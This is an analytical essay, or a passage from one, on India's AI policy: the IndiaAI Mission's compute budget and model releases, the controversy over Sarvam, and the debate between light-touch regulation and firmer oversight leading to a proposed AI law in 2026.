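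The Mission's compute budget, worth roughly $550 million at the 2024 exchange rate, would pay for more than a hundred GPT-3 training runs at $4.6 million each, but only two or three runs at 46 times that price. This strengthens Nandi's case for also supporting small models and models for particular fields, which need much less compute.

### Why India lacked foundation models

In 2024 Nandi and Yadav blamed India's lack of foundation models on a shortage of text as well as on impatient investors. Companies build large language models for languages that are common online, because those promise the most revenue, and no Indian language was among the ten most common. For languages with few speakers, even projects meant to fill the gap might not be viable.

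AI4Bharat had made some progress by then, with 251 billion tokens of training data in 22 Indian languages. a16z's figures imply that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. India therefore had nearly enough text to train one model of that generation, but only if it pooled all 22 languages, some of which must have contributed very little.

Subsidised GPUs reduce the money a start-up must raise before it has a product, which helps when investors are impatient. They do not create more text in Santali or Bodo, but developers can make better use of the text that exists, and one of the Mission's teams has tried to do so.

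### What the Mission has produced

By August 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals for foundation models, 12 for large multimodal models and eight for small language models. Twelve teams are developing them. Outlook Business' *Explained* (2025) describes what the first four teams had agreed to build, and Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) lists several of the models released by November 2026.

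| Team | Plan in 2025 | Released by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | 120 billion parameters | Models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters |
| Soket | 120 billion parameters | EKA-1 |
| Gnani AI | 14 billion parameters, for voice | A speech-to-speech model |
| Gan AI | 70 billion parameters, for speech | Still in development |
| BharatGen | – | Several multilingual models |
| ZenteiQ | – | Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B |
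| Avataar AI | – | A video-generation model |
| Chariot | – | Chariot-1 language and speech models |

Sarvam came close to its planned model size. Fractal, Tech Mahindra and Shodh AI are among the teams that expect to release models over the next 12 to 15 months, which would put some releases in 2028.

MeitY launched Chariot-1 on 26 November. According to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the developers trained it from scratch in India. MeitY describes Chariot as one of the first four teams, but the 2025 list has no company of that name, so the company may have changed its name. Chariot-1's most interesting feature is a shared alphabet that represents 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts with 350 letters. This lets a model recognise similar words across languages with different scripts, so it can learn more from limited text.

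The developers report that this method needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's GPT tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. By a16z's rule, the computation needed rises in proportion to the number of tokens, so the saving could be large. They also report a 5–8% improvement in performance on Indian languages for the same compute. But IANS does not name the version of OpenAI's tokeniser or the tests used to measure the improvement, and gives no parameter counts. The results are evidence that the method is more efficient, but they do not show how well Chariot-1 compares with foreign models.

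An official told Business Standard that some of the Mission's models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. Without a named test, this figure means little, because a model might score 80% as high as a rival on simple translation and still fail almost every hard programming task.

### Money and the row over Sarvam

In 2025 officials were discussing whether to double the Mission's outlay to about Rs 20,000 crore, but had not settled the amounts or the timing. Business Standard still gave the original figure in November 2026. Bernstein, a wealth management firm quoted by Outlook Business, thought the existing fund was "spread thinly across a handful of startups" and would barely register globally. That objection is fair if the aim is to match American companies, but weaker if the aim is to serve Indian languages those companies neglect.

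The government may recover some of its spending on compute. Companies keep the intellectual property in models the Mission supports, but Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government could receive a small stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised compute. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

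Sarvam drew criticism in November 2026 when it began selling access to Chinese models alongside its own. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI as the developers. According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), the government denied that Sarvam had misused the Mission's support, and the company said its commercial service ran on GPUs it had bought with private money.

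The new service is less of a betrayal than its critics suggested. The Chinese models are open-weight, so Sarvam can run them on machines in India, and its customers can change models without changing supplier. The service fits Nandi and Yadav's idea of collaborative self-reliance, but it suggests that Sarvam's own models do not meet all its customers' needs. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* (2026), blame government policy more than the company, arguing that officials have backed selected companies without creating the wider industry those companies need.

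The government may now create demand itself, as Mohanty recommended in 2024. Officials told Business Standard that they might ask critical departments, including those in defence, to avoid foreign frontier models completely. This would give Indian developers customers and put idle GPUs to use. It could also leave those departments with worse tools, and they will need published test results to judge how much worse.

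## Light-touch regulation and ORF's case for more oversight

Light-touch regulation means governing AI through existing laws, voluntary commitments and official guidance, without a dedicated AI law. Companies still have legal duties under this approach. In India, the Information Technology Act of 2000 covers platforms that host deepfakes, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers personal data in training sets. *India's AI Governance Regime* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) lists both acts, along with sector-specific regulations, as the rules that served in place of an AI law in February 2026.

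The European Union has a dedicated law, the AI Act, which classifies systems as posing unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024, *India's Advance on AI Regulation*). The Act bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk and requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit, to meet certain duties before selling them. In India, a regulator can usually act only after someone breaks a more general law.

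### The March 2024 advisory

The government has been inconsistent about regulating AI. In April 2023 it told parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that included regulating high-risk AI systems.

On 1 March 2024 MeitY went much further and issued an advisory, effective immediately, that told companies to get the government's permission before deploying models that were unreliable or still being tested. After sharp criticism it withdrew the advisory and issued another without that demand. Nandi and colleagues write that the replacement still requires companies to stop their AI from enabling unlawful acts, prevent bias, protect elections and warn users that the output may be unreliable.

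An official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that another agency was responsible for the first version, and that MeitY preferred light-touch regulation. Companies learned that the lack of an AI law did not protect them from sudden demands. No statute set out when the government could require approval, so officials could ask for it in one document and drop it in the next. A law could have protected the public and given companies more certainty.

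### What the 2025 Guidelines ask for

A committee that MeitY set up in July 2025 drafted the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the ministry released in November. The guidelines begin with seven principles, or sutras: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Several repeat NITI Aayog's principles of 2021. "Innovation over restraint" is new, and means that responsible innovation should come before caution when other things are equal. In practice, a regulator who can't tell whether a system is harmful should probably let it go ahead.

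According to the official summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), companies should obey existing law, adopt voluntary codes, publish reports on the risks of their systems and give people a way to complain. Regulators should avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary, which would normally rule out the kind of demand MeitY made in March 2024.

The committee also recommended an AI Governance Group, advised by an expert committee, to coordinate policy across government. The AI Safety Institute would do research, draft standards and testing methods, and give technical advice to regulators and industry. PIB mentions no power for the institute to inspect a model against a company's wishes or to delay its release. Enforcement stays with bodies such as the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which regulates banks.

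In the short term, the action plan calls for the government to set up the new bodies and look for gaps in the law. The government would then amend existing laws, build a database of AI incidents and try out regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision. New laws would follow in the long term, though PIB gives no dates. The committee conceded that voluntary frameworks lack legal force, and that the law is unclear about who is liable when a developer, a company using the system and an end user all contribute to a harm.

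### "Moving Horizons"

ORF's researchers had been discussing firmer oversight for some time. In November 2023 the foundation hosted a meeting of 25 people from business, think tanks and universities. In *AI Governance in India*, Sharma (2023) and three ORF researchers concluded from the meeting that new laws might be unnecessary because existing ones could deal with harms such as deepfakes and data breaches. They still recommended an agency to license AI providers, and said all developers should use licensed providers.

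These recommendations are hard to reconcile. An agency would need a legal basis to exclude unlicensed companies from the market, and none of the existing laws that Sharma names obviously provides one. Licensing might also hurt the small developers the report aimed to protect, since a large cloud company can afford a licence much more easily than a start-up can.

ORF's most developed proposal came in June 2024, when Saran, Nandi and Patil (2024), in *Moving Horizons*, applied responsive regulation to AI. The idea, which they take from the criminologist John Braithwaite, is that a regulator starts with support and persuasion and escalates to sanctions when these fail. Companies are more likely to cooperate early on if they believe that the regulator can escalate. The framework has four components:

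1. Governments develop the capacity to notice new problems, work out whom they affect and choose the right department to respond.
2. Regulators map risks by severity and cause, and assign responsibility for them among the companies involved.
3. Government, business, users and academics agree on standards that let companies demonstrate what they have done to reduce harm, and revise them as the technology changes.
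4. Regulators escalate from self-regulation to industry and professional bodies, then to government regulators, and finally to shutting a system down.

### A lending model that rejects women

Suppose a bank buys a model to decide who gets a small loan. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same incomes and repayment records, it approves 600 men but only 420 women. The model isn't given anyone's sex, but it gives lower scores to applicants with breaks in employment, which are more common among women, even though in this example the breaks do not predict default.

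| Step | Who would act | What they could do | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The bank and its software supplier | Compare approval rates, correct the model and reopen rejected applications | A general legal duty to test for bias and publish the results |
| Industry body | A lenders' association | Test the model against a shared code and expel a bank that ignores it | The power to seize records or order compensation |
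| Government regulator | The RBI | Order the bank to stop | Direct authority over the software supplier |
| Shutdown | Not specified | Withdraw the model from every company that uses it | A clear legal power to do so |

The RBI is in the strongest position, because its code for banks already forbids discrimination by sex. But stopping one bank from using the model would leave it in use elsewhere if the supplier also sold it to companies that the RBI does not supervise. It would also still be unclear whether the bank or the supplier owed the women compensation.

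A larger problem is that the escalation might never begin. A woman who is refused a loan can't tell that men with the same record got one. Only someone with the bank's data can see the pattern, and the bank has little reason to publish it. Saran and colleagues do not say who decides that self-regulation has failed, or how long a company has to fix the problem. But they let the starting point depend on how severe the risk is, so the RBI would not always have to wait for a lenders' association to try first.

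### The comparison with vaccine trials

Saran and colleagues also propose testing AI in stages before it reaches the market. They compare this with Covid-19 vaccines, which went through controlled tests and then population-scale testing before commercial use, even though lives were at stake. A bank, for example, could test its model on old applications, then use it in a few branches where staff check every refusal.

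The comparison with vaccines works well for a first release but less well afterwards, because a test of one version of a model is weak evidence about later versions. A vaccine keeps the formula that regulators approved, but a bank might retrain its model every month or change the score an applicant needs. If the bank's model depends on a foreign foundation model, the foundation model's developer may also update it without asking the bank.

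Saran and colleagues partly deal with this by asking for annual or periodic audits. But an annual audit of a model that changes monthly would examine only one version in twelve. Flu vaccines may be a better comparison, because their strains change regularly and regulators accept an update on less evidence than they require for a new vaccine. Similarly, a new lending model would get a full test and each significant change would get a shorter one, while the bank monitored approval rates throughout. The sandboxes in the 2025 Guidelines could help with the first test, but the model would still need to be checked once it is in general use.

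### Principles without penalties

Saran and colleagues call non-binding ethical principles "toothless", partly because a company can ignore them without consequences. The principles can also conflict with technical needs, as when protecting privacy makes it harder to collect representative data.

They criticise international AI governance and mention India's principles without criticising them, but their argument also applies to the Responsible AI principles. A bank could endorse equality, non-discrimination and privacy and still approve 180 fewer women than men. It might cite privacy as a reason not to record applicants' sex, which would make the bias much harder to find. Someone has to decide which principle takes priority, and NITI Aayog's papers gave nobody the legal power to do so.

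Binding rules also need to be specific. Saran and colleagues observe that the Council of Europe's AI treaty of May 2024 is legally binding but leaves its obligations vague and does not explicitly address liability. A legal duty to be fair would be harder for a bank to follow, and for a regulator to enforce, than a duty to compare approval rates for men and women every month.

### A regulator and a profession of auditors

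In the January 2025 volume, Nandi, Chandola and Chakravarty called for a central body to "ensure, assess, and enforce regulatory compliance". They argued that AI cuts across too many sectors for separate institutions to manage alone, and gave Spain's AI supervisory agency as an example. However, Spain created its agency to enforce the EU's AI Act, and India has no equivalent law. The AI Governance Group that MeitY's committee later proposed would handle coordination but not enforcement.

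Nandi put more weight on existing laws in September 2025. Writing about an earlier draft of the guidelines, she supported the plan to combine those laws with technical tools, though she thought the laws would need adapting. She also thought the plan lacked a profession of AI auditors who would follow common standards and be legally liable for their work. She suggested building on a 2023 standard from the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems.

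In the lending case, an auditor would check the bank's approvals against such a standard. The auditor's liability matters because the bank would probably choose and pay the auditor, who would otherwise have a reason to be lenient. A bank that suspects its model is biased is the least likely to order an audit voluntarily, so the scheme needs compulsory audits, at least for high-risk uses. The RBI might be able to require them of banks under its existing powers, but many other users of AI have no comparable regulator. The rejected women would have no contract with the auditor, so they would need a clear legal right to claim against it.

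These proposals fit together fairly well if auditors give the regulator the evidence *Moving Horizons* needs that self-regulation has failed. It is less clear who would then enforce the rules. Nandi supported a committee of ministries with a technical secretariat, but did not repeat the call for a central regulator or explain whether the committee would replace it. Neither a committee nor an auditor could shut down a model without new powers.

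The most coherent version of ORF's case for more oversight would call for a short law that makes audits compulsory for high-risk uses and lets existing regulators withdraw harmful models. Such a law would be much narrower than the EU's AI Act but would still go beyond what participants in ORF's 2023 meeting thought necessary. These ORF publications all came out before the final Guidelines, so they are not responses to that text.

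### Whether voluntary rules are enough

The government's main argument for waiting is that an early law would hold back innovation. Mohanty, a lead author of the Guidelines, told DW that India's approach was "balanced, agile and flexible" and contrasted it with the EU's detailed Act. None of the industry representatives Mohanty and Sahu interviewed in 2024 supported a standalone AI law, and most of their civil society interviewees opposed a comprehensive one for the time being. The disagreement is mainly about whether particular duties should be binding.

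The innovation argument is weaker on that narrower question. Making every start-up wait for official approval could delay useful products, but requiring a bank to test its lending model would not prevent anyone from building one. One scholar interviewed by Mohanty and Sahu called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that benefited established companies. But their interviews record opinions and can't show how much investment a law would deter.

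Critics of the Guidelines focus on enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (2025) objects that the committee blamed poor enforcement of existing laws but offered little to improve it. Law School Policy Review (2026) argues that non-binding rules work only where companies usually comply and regulators can monitor them, and that India has struggled with both. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, called in The Wire for binding duties for high-risk systems and stronger protection against surveillance and discrimination. Malhotra, in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, would judge the Guidelines by whether citizens get tangible protection.

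The committee's admission that voluntary frameworks lack legal force supports the critics, as do concerns about independence. Some of the activists in Mohanty and Sahu's study distrusted the industry's lobbying for self-regulation, and the government has a conflict of interest because MeitY funds Indian models and also leads on the rules for them. A regulator of the kind ORF's authors propose would need to be independent of both the ministry and the companies.

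### The move towards a law in 2026

At the start of 2026, the government opposed a general AI law. It had told the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025 that existing laws and sector regulators were enough at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

In February, the Indian government tightened its rules on deepfakes by amending the regulations for online platforms rather than passing a new act. Platforms must now take down AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it. The amendment shows that the government can impose strict duties quickly under existing law, but it would not help a woman whose bank wrongly refused her a loan.

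By July officials had changed their position. In The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026), the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, accepts that existing provisions had dealt adequately with initial concerns, but says "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, went further on 23 October, telling a conference that the risks of AI now warranted a law. According to EconoTimes, he did not explain what had prompted the change.

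On 8 October, Vaishnaw had promised a consultation paper within a month. The paper was to focus on safety and deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), but he also wanted industry to take primary responsibility for tackling the risks. A future law might therefore still rely heavily on self-regulation.

The consultation paper was about a month late when Hindustan Times published *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) on 6 December. The ministry's explanation is understandable given that week's global concern about AI and encryption, but it could justify almost any delay because models will keep advancing. Saran and colleagues expected this problem and wanted standards that regulators would revise repeatedly. Under that approach, the government could consult now on who should have the power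 to demand an audit or withdraw a model, and leave the technical tests until later.
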